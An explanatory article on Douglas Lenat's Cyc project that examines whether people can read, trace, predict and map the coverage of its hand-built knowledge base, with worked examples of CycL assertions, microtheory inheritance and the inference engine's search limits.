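# Cyc: can people understand a hand-built knowledge base with millions of assertions?

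## What Cyc is, and four things that understanding it could mean

Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia") is an artificial intelligence project that aims to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in a form of logic that a computer can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 and led it for nearly four decades. Its central part is a knowledge base, a store of formal statements called assertions. Published counts put the number of assertions in the tens of millions. Many are too obvious for one adult to tell another. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

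People often propose hand-written knowledge as a legible alternative to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge arrays of numbers that no person wrote. Cycorp, which owns Cyc, markets it partly on that basis. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes it as AI that "Reasons Logically and Explains Itself Transparently". People have been writing assertions for Cyc for four decades, so it is a good test of whether a hand-written knowledge base stays legible as it grows.

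### The problem Lenat set out to solve

In the early 1980s, much of the commercial hope for artificial intelligence rested on expert systems, programs built from if-then rules that specialists supplied. These programs could do very well inside a narrow field and fail absurdly just outside it. In one often-repeated example, a medical program given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots concludes that the car has measles. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called this brittleness. They also complained that each new piece of knowledge took a person a long time to formulate and enter, a problem they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

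Lenat and colleagues thought a broad knowledge base would solve both problems. People who meet an unfamiliar problem fall back on general knowledge or borrow from a distant field. A doctor who is stuck might think of the illness as an invasion and ask what a general would do, which leads to ideas like containment. A program with a broad enough base could do the same. The base would also become easier to extend as it grew, because a person could add an entry by copying and editing a similar one, and a larger base would contain closer matches. They expected the program to suggest the match and eventually to do some of the editing.

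Lenat argued in 1995 that a program could not start by reading or learning from data, because both depend on the knowledge they are supposed to supply. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle this, so readers rely on what they know about police and demonstrators. Lenat therefore decided to write roughly a million axioms by hand, as a critical mass from which reading and machine learning could take over in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success".

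### From a consortium to a company

Cyc started at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that large American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computing programme. In 1983, a group that Lenat and the computer scientist Alan Kay had gathered at Stanford estimated that the project would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. The 1985 timetable allowed only roughly 150 person-years for the team to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by hand, then some 30,000 more by copying and editing.

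By 1990 the team had stopped encoding what encyclopedias contain and started encoding what their writers assume every reader already knows. It also replaced its original notation with a richer logical language, CycL. In the original notation, each concept was a frame (an entry with named slots to fill in). Frames worked well enough for "grebes are birds", but they were awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one party believes another party wants.

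At the end of 1994 the project left MCC and became a company, Cycorp, with Lenat as chief executive. Cycorp later released two partial versions of Cyc. OpenCyc, free to the public, first appeared in 2002 with about 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. Its last version, in 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, but the facts mostly placed things in categories, and the version left out the rules of thumb that make up much of common sense. ResearchCyc, which Cycorp licensed to researchers at no charge, had more of the rules and an English lexicon. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people had mistaken it for all of Cyc. By the end of 2019 it had also stopped supporting ResearchCyc.

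In between, Lenat announced that Cyc was more or less finished. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason a company named Lucid had begun selling applications of it. He immediately added that there was more to do, but that most of it belonged to specialisms such as finance or oncology. So "done" referred to the general layer. It can't have meant that Cyc had reached the 1995 goal of a system that would extend itself by reading and learning, since in 2016 Lucid's staff were still interviewing specialists and going through a client's documents for each new application.

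Lenat died in 2023. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote his last paper, judged in an obituary that Cyc had been "neither a success nor a failure, but somewhere in between". He thought its biggest problem, from an academic point of view, was that it is proprietary. Outsiders have therefore rarely been able to count its contents themselves, which affects nearly everything anyone can say about Cyc, including the figures below.

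In September 2026 Cycorp, based in Austin, was still presenting itself as a provider of "Machine Reasoning AI", with hospital operations and supply chains as its main examples. Its chief executive, Stephen Garrison, earlier ran a hospital management company. The products Cycorp lists are for assigning billing codes, contesting insurers' refusals to pay, and forecasting how long a patient will stay. The sales argument has changed little. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* offers hospitals "continuous explainability and auditability".

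### Size and cost

| Year | Concepts | Assertions | Person-years | Cost | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989–90 | about 50,000 | about 1 million | – | – | Lenat and his colleague R. Guha |
| 1995 | about 100,000 | about 1 million by hand, "millions more" inferred | about 100 | – | Lenat |
| First decade | – | – | – | $100 million | Cycorp, in a later company history |
| 2001–02 | – | about 1.5 million | – | $60 million to date | Published accounts of the time |
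| 2017 | about 1.5 million | about 24.5 million | well over 1,000 | – | Widely repeated, with no named reporter |
| About 2022 | – | about 30 million | about 2,000 | about $200 million | Pieced together from statements by Lenat and Cycorp |
| To date | – | – | – | "hundreds of millions" | Cycorp |

The columns don't show smooth growth. The staff re-entered the knowledge in the new language between 1990 and 1995, so the million assertions counted in 1995 are not the same ones counted in 1990. The number of concepts also jumped partly because people changed what they counted. Lenat's 100,000 in 1995 were general concepts, whereas about a million of the 1.5 million terms in the 2017 figure are individual things, such as particular people, places and events.

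Lenat called the exact totals a red herring, with good reason. Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One general assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand like "surgeons are doctors", made it unnecessary to write another million like "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that wanted an impressive number could have written the million. Counts of concepts can mislead in the same way, because CycL has functions that build new terms from old ones. For example, LiquidForm applied to nitrogen denotes liquid nitrogen without anyone adding an entry for it. A knowledge base can therefore become able to express more while its counts stay the same, or the reverse.

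The cost figures contradict each other. If Cycorp spent $100 million in the first decade, the total can't have been $60 million in 2002. Dividing the $100 million by Lenat's person-century for roughly the same decade gives a million dollars per person-year, about ten times the rate that the 2022 totals imply. The $100 million probably either covers much besides writing assertions or is too high. The figure of 2,000 person-years is easier to believe, and it falls in the middle of the range that the Stanford group guessed in 1983.

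### A fact, a rule and a query

Here is a fact in CycL:

```
(#$isa #$BillClinton #$UnitedStatesPresident)
```

This assertion means that Bill Clinton is one of the presidents of the United States. The relation comes first, followed by the things it relates. The prefix `#$` marks a fixed term, and `isa` links an individual to a collection it belongs to.

A rule has the same shape but contains variables, which begin with a question mark:

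```
(#$implies
  (#$and (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET)
         (#$genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET))
  (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))
```

The relation `genls` connects a narrower collection to a wider one, as in "all trees are plants". So the rule means that anything in the narrower collection is also in the wider one. Cyc's ontology consists of terms such as `#$UnitedStatesPresident`, relations such as `isa`, and their arrangement from general to specific. Trained staff, whom Cycorp calls ontologists, build the ontology and write the assertions in its vocabulary.

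A query is a statement with a gap in it. Suppose the base also contains the assertion that every United States president is a person, and someone enters `(#$isa ?WHO #$Person)`, which amounts to asking who is a person. The inference engine, the software that derives answers, looks for terms that would make the statement true. It matches the rule's variables to Bill Clinton, the presidents and the persons, and returns Bill Clinton as an answer, though nobody ever wrote that he is a person. It can also return a justification, the record of the two facts and the rule that it used. (In practice Cyc has specialised modules for steps as common as this one.)

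### Four senses of understanding

The claim that people can understand such a system could mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Readability is whether a person can say what a single assertion means. A reader can go wrong by relying on the terms' resemblance to English words, which makes the examples above look easy but which the engine does not use. Lenat and colleagues showed how with the sentence "Grebes have small wings". The wings could be small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds, or with the rest of the grebe. They counted six meanings and gave each its own relation, with names like `relativeMagnitude` and `relPartMagnitude`. In the source article, the sentence has the sixth meaning, which compares the grebe's ratio of wing to body with the ratio in typical water birds. Anyone reading the entry has to know how the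 six relations differ.

Traceability means that a person can follow the system's reasoning after it has reached a conclusion. The Clinton answer takes one step, but Cycorp advertises arguments that are "hundreds or even thousands of steps long", and a person who has the record of such an argument may not be able to follow it.

Predictability means being able to say beforehand what the system will conclude or fail to conclude. Knowledge of coverage means being able to say what the knowledge base contains and lacks.

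A toy base of five assertions is enough to pull these apart:

1. Maria is a surgeon.
2. Maria works the night shift.
3. Every surgeon is a doctor.
4. Doctors are normally awake at noon.
5. People who work the night shift are normally not awake at noon.

All five assertions are readable, though "works the night shift" could mean this week or always. Suppose someone asks whether Maria is awake at noon. Assertions 1, 3 and 4 support yes, and assertions 2 and 5 support no. Lenat described Cyc as handling such cases by collecting the arguments on each side and comparing them, with the help of further assertions that one statement is less likely than another. The toy base has no such assertions. A person could understand every line of it and still be unable to predict the engine's answer, because that depends on how the engine compares arguments, which is not written in the base.

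Suppose the engine answers no, and shows that it gave the argument from 2 and 5 priority over the argument from 1, 3 and 4. Anyone can follow that in a few seconds, so the same base is traceable. At this size, it is also easy to know what the base covers. If someone asks whether Maria could be eating lunch at noon, they can read the list and see that it contains nothing about eating, not even that a person has to be awake to do it. The justification for the earlier answer would not have revealed this gap, since it lists only what the engine used.

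Small changes produce other combinations. If we replace each name with a code, so that Maria becomes C17 and being awake becomes R4, the engine works as before. A patient person can still check that each step follows from the last without knowing what any of it is about. If the engine instead follows a published policy that the shorter argument always wins, and prints only yes or no, its answer about Maria is easy to predict, but there is no trace to read.

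Predictability and knowledge of coverage are harder to separate because of the word "normally". Assertion 4 is a default, a statement that holds unless further knowledge defeats it, as is most of what Cyc contains outside mathematics. If assertions 2 and 5 were deleted, the answer to the question about noon would be yes, but this would be obvious only to someone who knew that nothing else in the base counted against it. Cyc narrows the problem by keeping assertions in separate contexts, so that not every assertion bears on every question. Even within a context, though, a person has to know what is absent as well as what is present to predict a conclusion that rests on a default. A person can check three assertions at a glance, but checking 24 million takes a search, and the searcher must already have thought of what might defeat the conclusion.

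## How contexts keep contradictory assertions apart

Cyc had no contexts for its first five years. Lenat explained in 1995 that the staff reworded each assertion to hold as generally as possible and added it to one common pool. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), he recalled that this became harder as the pool grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided the pool into hundreds of contexts, which Cyc's builders also call microtheories. Each is a named group of assertions that share assumptions, for example that the people involved are healthy adults living in the present day. Lenat's colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote most of the software for contexts and made them the subject of his 1991 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications*.

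### Why the team gave up on one consistent base

Everyday rules depend on more conditions than anyone writes down. Lenat took the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and listed more than twenty conditions, including that the person isn't a baby and has a hand free, the wind is weaker than a hurricane, umbrellas have been invented, and the rain isn't the ammonia rain of Venus. He warned that people always feel they have found the last condition, just as programmers always feel they have found the last bug. In a common pool of assertions, the writer has to include all these conditions in the rule and repeat them in the next rule about rain. If the writer leaves them out, the rule will eventually conflict with something else in the pool.

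Extra conditions don't resolve every conflict between assertions. Pigs can't talk, but they can in the novel *Animal Farm*. Two doctors may disagree about a treatment, and a useful knowledge base might need to include both opinions.

In classical logic, a single conflict of this kind is enough to ruin the whole pool. Suppose it contains both "Pigs can talk" and "Pigs cannot talk". Then anyone can argue as follows:

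1. Pigs can talk. (This is in the pool.)
2. Pigs can talk, or the Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.)
3. Pigs cannot talk. (This is also in the pool.)
4. The Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from 2 and 3, because 3 rules out the first half of 2.)

The same four steps can prove any other statement, including "The Moon is not made of cheese". Because every statement is now provable, a proof is no longer evidence that a statement is true, however many of the other assertions are true. In practice, a program with limited time may never find such a proof, but its users still can't tell which answers depend on the contradiction.

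It is difficult to keep the whole base consistent by checking each new assertion against everything already there, because contradictions depend on how assertions combine. In the 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum pointed out that the builders of a system can never be sure in advance how it will use the knowledge it already has. In the 1991 version, they proposed the Local Consistency Hypothesis, which holds that a very large knowledge base doesn't need to be consistent as a whole, and probably can't be, but does need to be locally consistent. Microtheories provide the definition of "local" that the hypothesis needs to be useful.

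### What ist and genlMt mean

CycL has a relation called `ist`, for "is true". The expression `(ist C P)` means that the assertion P is true in the context C. With some invented names, the two statements about pigs become:

```
(ist AnimalFarmMt (canTalk Pigs))
(ist BiologyMt (not (canTalk Pigs)))
```

These are compatible, just as "In the novel, pigs can talk" is compatible with a biology textbook. The argument about the Moon fails because it needs "Pigs can talk" and "Pigs cannot talk" in the same context. Storing both in separate contexts also differs from storing "Pigs can talk or pigs cannot talk", which is true whatever pigs can do and so implies nothing useful. *Microtheories*, a paper on using contexts in the humanities, points out that the combined sentence also leaves no record of where each claim came from.

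Contexts can also separate more and less precise versions of the same statement. In a February 1990 email, *some very preliminary ideas on emotions and lifting*, Guha (1990) gave the example of Fred, who is happy at his graduation about becoming a graduate. In the least precise of three contexts, Fred is simply happy, and the topic is left implicit. The second context connects his happiness with the graduation, and the third also includes what about the graduation pleases him.

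In the early design, each context had two parts. Its content was the set of assertions true in it, and its assumptions were extra conditions on each of those assertions. To use an assertion in another context, a person or the software has to lift it by adding whatever assumptions the two contexts don't share. Lenat gave the example of the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In a context for the cult's beliefs, the assertion is just that there is a UFO behind the comet. Lifted into a context for the editorial views of the *New York Times*, it becomes "If the Heaven's Gate cult's beliefs are right, then there is a UFO behind the comet".

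Lifting is easy when the second context is a more specific version of the first, such as baseball games compared with sporting events. By default all the assumptions still hold, so the assertion can move unchanged. CycL has the relation `genlMt` for this case. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, gives this example:

```
(genlMt FolkPsychologyMt HumanActivitiesMt)
```

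It means that FolkPsychologyMt inherits from HumanActivitiesMt, which has over 2,000 facts about everyday human actions. In general, if P is true in G, and S inherits from G, then P is true in S. The reverse doesn't follow. Inheritance also continues through any number of links, so we can define what is visible from a context C as

```
visible(C) = own(C) ∪ own(G1) ∪ own(G2) ∪ ... ∪ own(Gn)
```

where own(C) is the set of assertions placed directly in C, and G1 to Gn are all the contexts that C inherits from, directly or through others. The engine answers a question asked in C by reasoning from visible(C). Local consistency then requires each such set to be free of contradictions.

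The contents of the top context, BaseKB, are visible from all ordinary contexts. OpenCyc also has EverythingPSC, the union of all the other contexts, which Forbus calls "strongly inconsistent". He recommends using it only to find facts and thereby identify which contexts to reason in. The `genlMt` links hold in every context, because a link that held in only some would lead to what he calls "terrible logical tangles".

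### A worked example with six contexts

Here is an invented set of contexts for a hospital. Every assertion in it holds without exception, though most of Cyc's assertions are defaults.

| Context | Inherits directly from | Its own assertions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | – | 1. Every patient is a person. |
| Hospital | Base | 2. Every inpatient is a patient. 3. Every inpatient receives a discharge letter. |
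| Admissions | Hospital | 4. Ana occupied a bed on the ward. 5. Ana's stay included exactly one midnight. |
| Ward | Admissions | 6. Everyone who occupies a bed on the ward is an inpatient. 7. A nurse checks every inpatient at 6 a.m. |
| Insurer | Hospital | 8. Nobody whose stay includes fewer than two midnights is an inpatient. 9. The insurer pays the inpatient rate for every inpatient, and only the lower outpatient rate for every other patient. |
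| Claims | Insurer and Admissions | 10. Ana is a patient. |

To find what is visible from Ward, start with its own assertions, 6 and 7, and follow the links upward. Admissions contributes 4 and 5, Hospital contributes 2 and 3, and Base contributes 1:

```
visible(Ward) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}
```

It follows from 4 and 6 that Ana is an inpatient, so she receives a discharge letter and a nurse checks her at 6 a.m.

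Claims has one assertion of its own. It also inherits 8 and 9 from Insurer, 4 and 5 from Admissions, and 1, 2 and 3 from the contexts above those:

```
visible(Claims) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10}
```

It follows from 5 and 8 that Ana is not an inpatient. Since she is a patient, the insurer pays only the outpatient rate. We can't conclude anything about a letter or a nurse.

So "Is Ana an inpatient?" gets a yes in Ward and a no in Claims. It gets no answer in the other four contexts. For example, the two-midnight rule is visible from Insurer but Ana's stay isn't, and her stay is visible from Admissions but neither rule about inpatients is.

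Now suppose that someone preparing a bill wants it to list the nurse's checks. Assertion 7 is in Ward, so they add one link:

```
(genlMt Claims Ward)
```

All ten assertions are now visible from Claims. Assertions 4 and 6 imply that Ana is an inpatient, while 5 and 8 imply that she is not. It also follows that the insurer pays the inpatient rate for her and that it pays only the outpatient rate. The discharge letter and the nurse's check follow too, but under classical logic so does everything else, so a proof in Claims no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The other five contexts are unaffected because inheritance runs only one way, but any context that later inherits from Claims will inherit the contradiction.

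Nobody edited an assertion, and none of the ten is a mistake in the context where its writer put it. The contradiction arises only when assertions 4, 5, 6 and 8 are combined, and no two or three of the ten contradict each other. The Claims context still has only one assertion of its own, so checking each context's own contents would find nothing wrong.

The person preparing the bill could have avoided the problem by lifting assertion 7 alone. Its condition uses "inpatient" in the ward's sense, so in Claims it should become "A nurse checks everyone who occupies a bed on the ward at 6 a.m." This supplies the information needed for the bill without affecting the rate. But someone has to notice that the two contexts use "inpatient" differently. Another option is to create two terms from the start, one for the ward's inpatients and one for the insurer's, as the Cyc team did with the six meanings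 of "small wings". The assertions would then be longer but would mean the same thing in every context.

### How much checking contexts save

*The Cyc Knowledge Base*, an early description of the system, gives two reasons for having microtheories. They let Cyc keep assertions that appear to contradict each other, and they focus the engine's search. Microtheories also reduce what a writer has to check. Lenat suggested that a base of n assertions should ideally have about √n contexts with about √n assertions each, so a base of a million would have about a thousand contexts of about a thousand assertions. If a typical context inherits from ten others of the same size, 11,000 assertions are visible from it, or about 1 percent of the base.

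This is a large reduction, but checking is still hard. A set of 11,000 assertions contains about 600 trillion groups of four, and any of them could conflict in the way that 4, 5, 6 and 8 do. A person can't go through them all. Software isn't guaranteed to settle the question either, because no algorithm can always determine whether a set of statements is consistent in a language as expressive as first-order logic.

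The saving is also smaller for general assertions. If no other context inherits from Claims, someone who adds an assertion there needs to consider only what is visible from Claims. Someone who adds one to Hospital must also consider what is visible from each of the four contexts below it, and adding one to BaseKB means considering the entire knowledge base. Lenat therefore wanted very little in BaseKB, but he complained that staff were "backsliding" by putting assertions there instead of choosing a context.

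### What a reader has to know

Contexts let writers keep assertions short by leaving out shared assumptions, which readers then have to supply. Lenat gives the example of MilInfantryCombatMt, a context for infantry combat in which any person mentioned is assumed to be male unless there is reason to think otherwise. There, "almost everyone over 30 has a wife" could be a reasonable rule. In a military context without that assumption, the rule has to be "almost every man over 30 has a wife", and in a context that is neither military nor male by default, "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". A reader who finds the original wording in a search result and doesn't look at the context will take it as a claim about people in general.

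Looking up the context may not be enough, because the Cyc team seldom wrote down its assumptions. According to Lenat, lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only simple special cases, such as inheritance. Written assumptions are mostly useful for the harder cases, so spelling them out brought little short-term benefit, and "very little" of that work "was ever done". So in 1998, a reader often had to guess an assertion's assumptions from the context's name, its comments and the other assertions in it. This is strong evidence against easy readability because it comes from the head of the project and concerns a mechanism he thought essential.

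The links between contexts have a similar problem. `genlMt` connects the United States in the 1920s to the United States in the twentieth century, where it means a shorter period; human activities to animal activities, where it means a narrower set of actors; and Newtonian physics to naive physics, where it means a more accurate theory. Lenat called it naive to have used one vague relation for all of these. The difference doesn't matter for computing which assertions are visible, but someone deciding whether an inherited assertion applies has to work out which kind of link it came through. A more accurate theory, for instance, will probably correct some of what it inherits.

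This problem gets worse as the hierarchy gets deeper. If the new link in the hospital example had gone from Insurer to Ward, Claims would have acquired the same contradiction without any change to its own list of links. To find the cause, a reader would have to examine the links of every context that Claims inherits from.

Contexts can also keep the engine from reaching an answer that the base's assertions support. Lenat described a case where the rule "if P then Q" is in one context and the fact P is in another. If someone asks about Q in a third context that doesn't inherit from both, the engine fails to conclude it. A search of the whole base easily finds both the rule and the fact, so a person might well predict the wrong result. To know what the base covers, a person therefore has to know both whether it contains a fact and which contexts the fact is visible from.

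### Lenat's twelve dimensions

By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat judged the original mechanism inadequate. He proposed describing each context by its position along twelve dimensions, rather than only naming it. To choose the dimensions, he and his colleagues had listed more than a hundred candidates and repeatedly merged the two most closely related until no close pairs remained.

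| Dimension | What it specifies |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute time | A particular period, such as the 1990s |
| Type of time | A kind of occasion, such as "just after eating" |
| Absolute place | A particular location, such as Paris |
| Type of place | A kind of location, such as "in bed" |
| Culture | The language, religion, age or wealth of the typical people involved |
| Sophistication and security | Who already knows this, and who could learn it |
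| Topic | The subject or use |
| Granularity | Which details to ignore |
| Modality | Who believes the content, or wants it to be true |
| Argument preference | How to settle disputes between arguments for and against |
| Justification | Whether the grounds are proof, observation, faith or something else |
| "Let's" | Local suppositions, as in "Let X be a person" |

A writer could start from the settings of a similar assertion and adjust a few of them, perhaps with sliders and buttons, instead of having to find the right context among thousands. The engine could compute some relationships between contexts from their settings, for example that 1986 falls within the 1980s, without someone having to add a link.

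This would have helped readers too, because a person can learn much more about an assertion's assumptions from twelve labelled settings than from a name like HumanActivitiesMt, but it would also have given them considerably more to read. Even ten possible values on each dimension give a trillion combinations, and Lenat accepted that some assumptions would fit none of the dimensions and would still need separate statements. Settings can also apply throughout a period or only at some point in it, and sometimes their order matters.

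Argument preference directly affects how predictable the engine's answers are. In the earlier example of Maria, the surgeon on the night shift, the engine's conclusion about whether she is awake at noon depends on how it compares two arguments. Lenat proposed putting the policy for comparing them in the context, where a person could read it. One context's policy might rank short arguments above long ones, and another's might rank experts' arguments above novices'. He wasn't sure that this belonged among the dimensions, since the right policy might depend more on the application than on the knowledge.

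It is unclear how far Cycorp carried out the plan. According to Lenat's paper, Cyc already had vocabulary for the dimensions, and Cycorp's *Technology Overview* still describes the knowledge base as occupying a "multidimensional context space". But Forbus's 2019 introduction to OpenCyc describes only named microtheories joined by `genlMt`, so the dimensions don't seem to have replaced the older scheme, at least in the public release.

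### Cycorp's defence of inconsistency

Cycorp argues that inconsistency between contexts is an advantage because clients often need to record conflicting views. Two experts may reach different conclusions from the same data, and Cyc can hold each one's rules in a separate microtheory, then report what each expert would recommend and why. Cycorp says its clients find that such answers help them avoid confirmation bias and groupthink. A company comparing plans can likewise keep each plan's predicted results separate.

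This is a good argument for having contexts. If the whole knowledge base had to be consistent, its writers would have to choose one expert or merge the two views, and the record of who held which view would be lost. The argument is less persuasive as an account of how people keep track of all of Cyc, because it concerns a few contexts that someone deliberately set up for comparison.

Cycorp compares the knowledge base as a whole to the Earth's surface. Everyone knows that the Earth is round, but people can live as though it were flat because it is flat locally. Similarly, nearby contexts in Cyc are mostly consistent with each other. As the engine reasons into more distant contexts, it will find contradictions, which it treats as a sign to stop going in that direction. Within any one context, the engine discards arguments that contradict themselves, such as the one about the Moon, before it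 compares the rest.

A surveyor can calculate how much error a flat map introduces over a given distance, and so knows when to stop trusting it. The analogy fails here because Cyc's contexts have no comparable measure. In the hospital example, Ward and Claims are close together, with the same patient and three shared ancestors, but they disagree completely about her status. Cycorp says "mostly consistent" but gives no figure for how often neighbouring contexts conflict.

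The philosopher Jack Copeland, an outside reviewer, examined Cyc's earlier design in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). He was disappointed by Lenat and Guha's published solutions to four long-standing problems, one of which was how to reason within an inconsistent set of beliefs.

Cycorp also uses microtheories to keep clients' confidential knowledge available only to certain applications. It acknowledges that an application without access to them could answer the same kinds of questions but would probably produce very different proofs. Someone who has studied one installation of Cyc may therefore be unable to predict how another will reason, even if both contain every assertion they have read.

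## How Cyc reaches a conclusion, and why that is hard to foresee

The assertions visible from a context logically determine which conclusions follow, but Cyc never works out all of those conclusions. Its answer also depends on which of its programs work on the question, in what order, and for how long.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know which of its warehouses are in the United States. With some invented names, the query in CycL is:

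```
(#$and (#$isa ?W #$Warehouse)
       (#$physicallyLocatedIn ?W #$UnitedStates))
```

People write queries and assertions in the CycL shown in the examples so far, which Cyc's builders call the epistemological level. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), a general theorem prover, a program that can derive consequences from any set of logical statements, could in principle work directly on this level, but "Very very slowly". Cyc therefore keeps other versions of its assertions at a heuristic level, in data structures that particular programs can use quickly. A program called the canonicalizer translates between the two levels.

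The translation can change an assertion's form. Suppose an ontologist enters "For every warehouse, there exists a manager", and someone asks who manages warehouse 17. The assertion contains no term for that manager that the engine could return, so the translator replaces "there exists" with a function, such as ManagerOf. The engine can then refer to the manager of warehouse 17 even if nobody has entered a name. As a result, someone who inspects the engine's reasoning may find terms that no ontologist wrote.

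Specialised modules do most of the reasoning at the heuristic level. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Some do one narrow task, such as applying the quadratic formula or balancing a chemical equation. The warehouse query needs a more general module, for relations that carry over along a chain. If a warehouse is in Austin, Austin is in Texas, and Texas is in the United States, then the warehouse is in the United States. Lenat and Marcus give the example of whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A theorem prover would have to search for the chain, which might have dozens of links. The module has already followed every chain and stored the results, so it can look up the answer in one step.

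The engine still has to choose where to start. Suppose the company has 40 warehouses and Cyc knows of a million things in the United States. If the engine lists the warehouses first, it has to look up only 40 locations, rather than check a million things in the United States. In 2007 Lenat's team counted 1,097 reasoning modules, four "tacticians" that chose among them, and one strategist above the tacticians. When a module makes progress, it posts the result in a shared workspace, and other modules can work on the rest of the problem.

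Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 90 percent of its time running modules, 9 percent on rules about whether to change tactics (for example, by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it), and 1 percent on rules about whether to change the whole strategy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat gave an example from calculus of a rule about problem-solving. If integration by parts leads to another integral that needs integration by parts, that's fine, but if it happens a third time, the approach probably won't work. CycL can express rules like this, so a person could in principle read how Cyc directs its search. But Cycorp has published only short descriptions of the control system, and an outsider can't use them to work out which module will run next.

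The search also has limits. Each module estimates how long it will take, and Cyc skips a module if the estimate is too long and interrupts one that overruns its estimate. Users can set a maximum time, a maximum number of answers, and a maximum number of steps that the engine may reason back from the question. Cyc had over 150 such settings. If each had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁴⁵ combinations, and the same query could succeed under one and fail under another. In 2007 Lenat's team found six combinations that could answer almost all of their test queries, so the interface could offer a choice of six instead of asking users to fill in 150 settings. A user can learn how six combinations behave, but some queries may still fail under all six and succeed under another.

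Some of the facts Cyc uses may not be in its knowledge base. Cycorp leaves fast-changing data, such as stock prices, in outside databases, which Cyc queries when it needs them. If a company keeps its list of warehouses this way, answers that depend on it can change without anyone editing Cyc.

### The general theorem prover

The general method that Cyc avoids is easiest to see in an example from Lenat and Marcus. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Are they smiling? The reasoning uses six common-sense rules:

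1. Assume the opposite of what you want to show, namely that the parent isn't smiling.
2. A person's daughter is one of their children, and people love their children, so the parent loves the girl.
3. People who see an event know who did what, and a first step is a significant accomplishment. So the parent knows that the girl has accomplished something significant.
4. Such news about someone you love makes you happy, and when something makes you happy, you smile. So the parent is smiling.
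5. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption is false.

A theorem prover works towards such a contradiction by repeatedly combining two statements to get a third. The procedure is the same whether the statements are about parents or pipelines. Cyc originally used a prover of this kind only when no specialised module could make progress.

In a footnote to the same paper, Lenat wrote that his team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years earlier. They had noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. He said the only effect of turning it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

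This was sensible, since a component that never finishes contributes nothing. But the million timeouts, which Cycorp counted itself, show only that the prover couldn't find answers within Cyc's limits. The queries may still have had answers. Now, if no module can make progress on a question, Cyc doesn't try anything else. Someone who works out by hand what follows logically from Cyc's assertions is using the prover's method, even though Cyc never runs the prover.

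### Expressiveness, speed and completeness

A better prover alone couldn't have solved this problem. Designers would like a language that can express whatever people say, a reasoning method that answers quickly, and a guarantee that the method is complete, meaning that it eventually finds every conclusion that follows from the assertions. They can't have all three. Cycorp ranks logical languages from least to most expressive, and says this is also the order from fastest to slowest.

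| Language | What it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propositional logic | Whole statements, without any internal structure | "P is true" |
| Restricted parts of first-order logic, including knowledge graphs | Things and fixed relations between them | Dogs are mammals, and Fido is a dog |
| Full first-order logic | "For all" and "there exists", in any combination | Anyone released from prison was earlier found guilty of a still earlier crime |
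| Second-order logic | Questions about the relations themselves | How are x and y related? |
| Higher-order logic | Statements about statements, including beliefs and wishes | One country believes that another wants a third to expect something |

Many systems gain speed by staying near the top of the table. Cycorp thinks this sacrifices too much, because people constantly say things that belong at the bottom. First-order logic has complete methods, but no one can say in advance how long they will take, and if the conclusion doesn't follow, they may run forever. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that higher-order logic, as logicians usually interpret it, has no complete method. Cyc keeps the expressive language and gives up completeness.

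Lenat drew a related distinction in the podcast between whether a machine can derive the same conclusions as a person and whether it can do so in a tenth of a second instead of ten hours or 10,000 years. Cycorp's white paper tends to blur this distinction. It states that if a person would infer something from certain statements in English, Cyc will infer the CycL version of it from the CycL versions of those statements. If this were literally true, people could easily predict Cyc's conclusions by working out what they would conclude themselves.

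Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp applies Cyc in a new field, Cyc sometimes gets the right answers but takes unacceptably long. The team then shows Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts, who can do the task quickly, and asks how they avoid all those steps. The result is often a new module. Cycorp made Cyc efficient at balancing chemical equations this way. So Cyc's speed on a type of question depends partly on whether an earlier application needed it. A person can't learn that history from the assertions, and Cyc may be slow on a question that people find easy because it doesn't have a module for it yet.

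### How quickly a search grows

Suppose ten rules apply at each step of a search and the answer is six steps away. After one step there are ten lines of reasoning, after two there are a hundred, and after six there are a million. By then the engine has applied a rule 1,111,110 times, which takes just under two minutes at 10,000 applications a second. An answer twelve steps away would take three and a half years, and a computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time.

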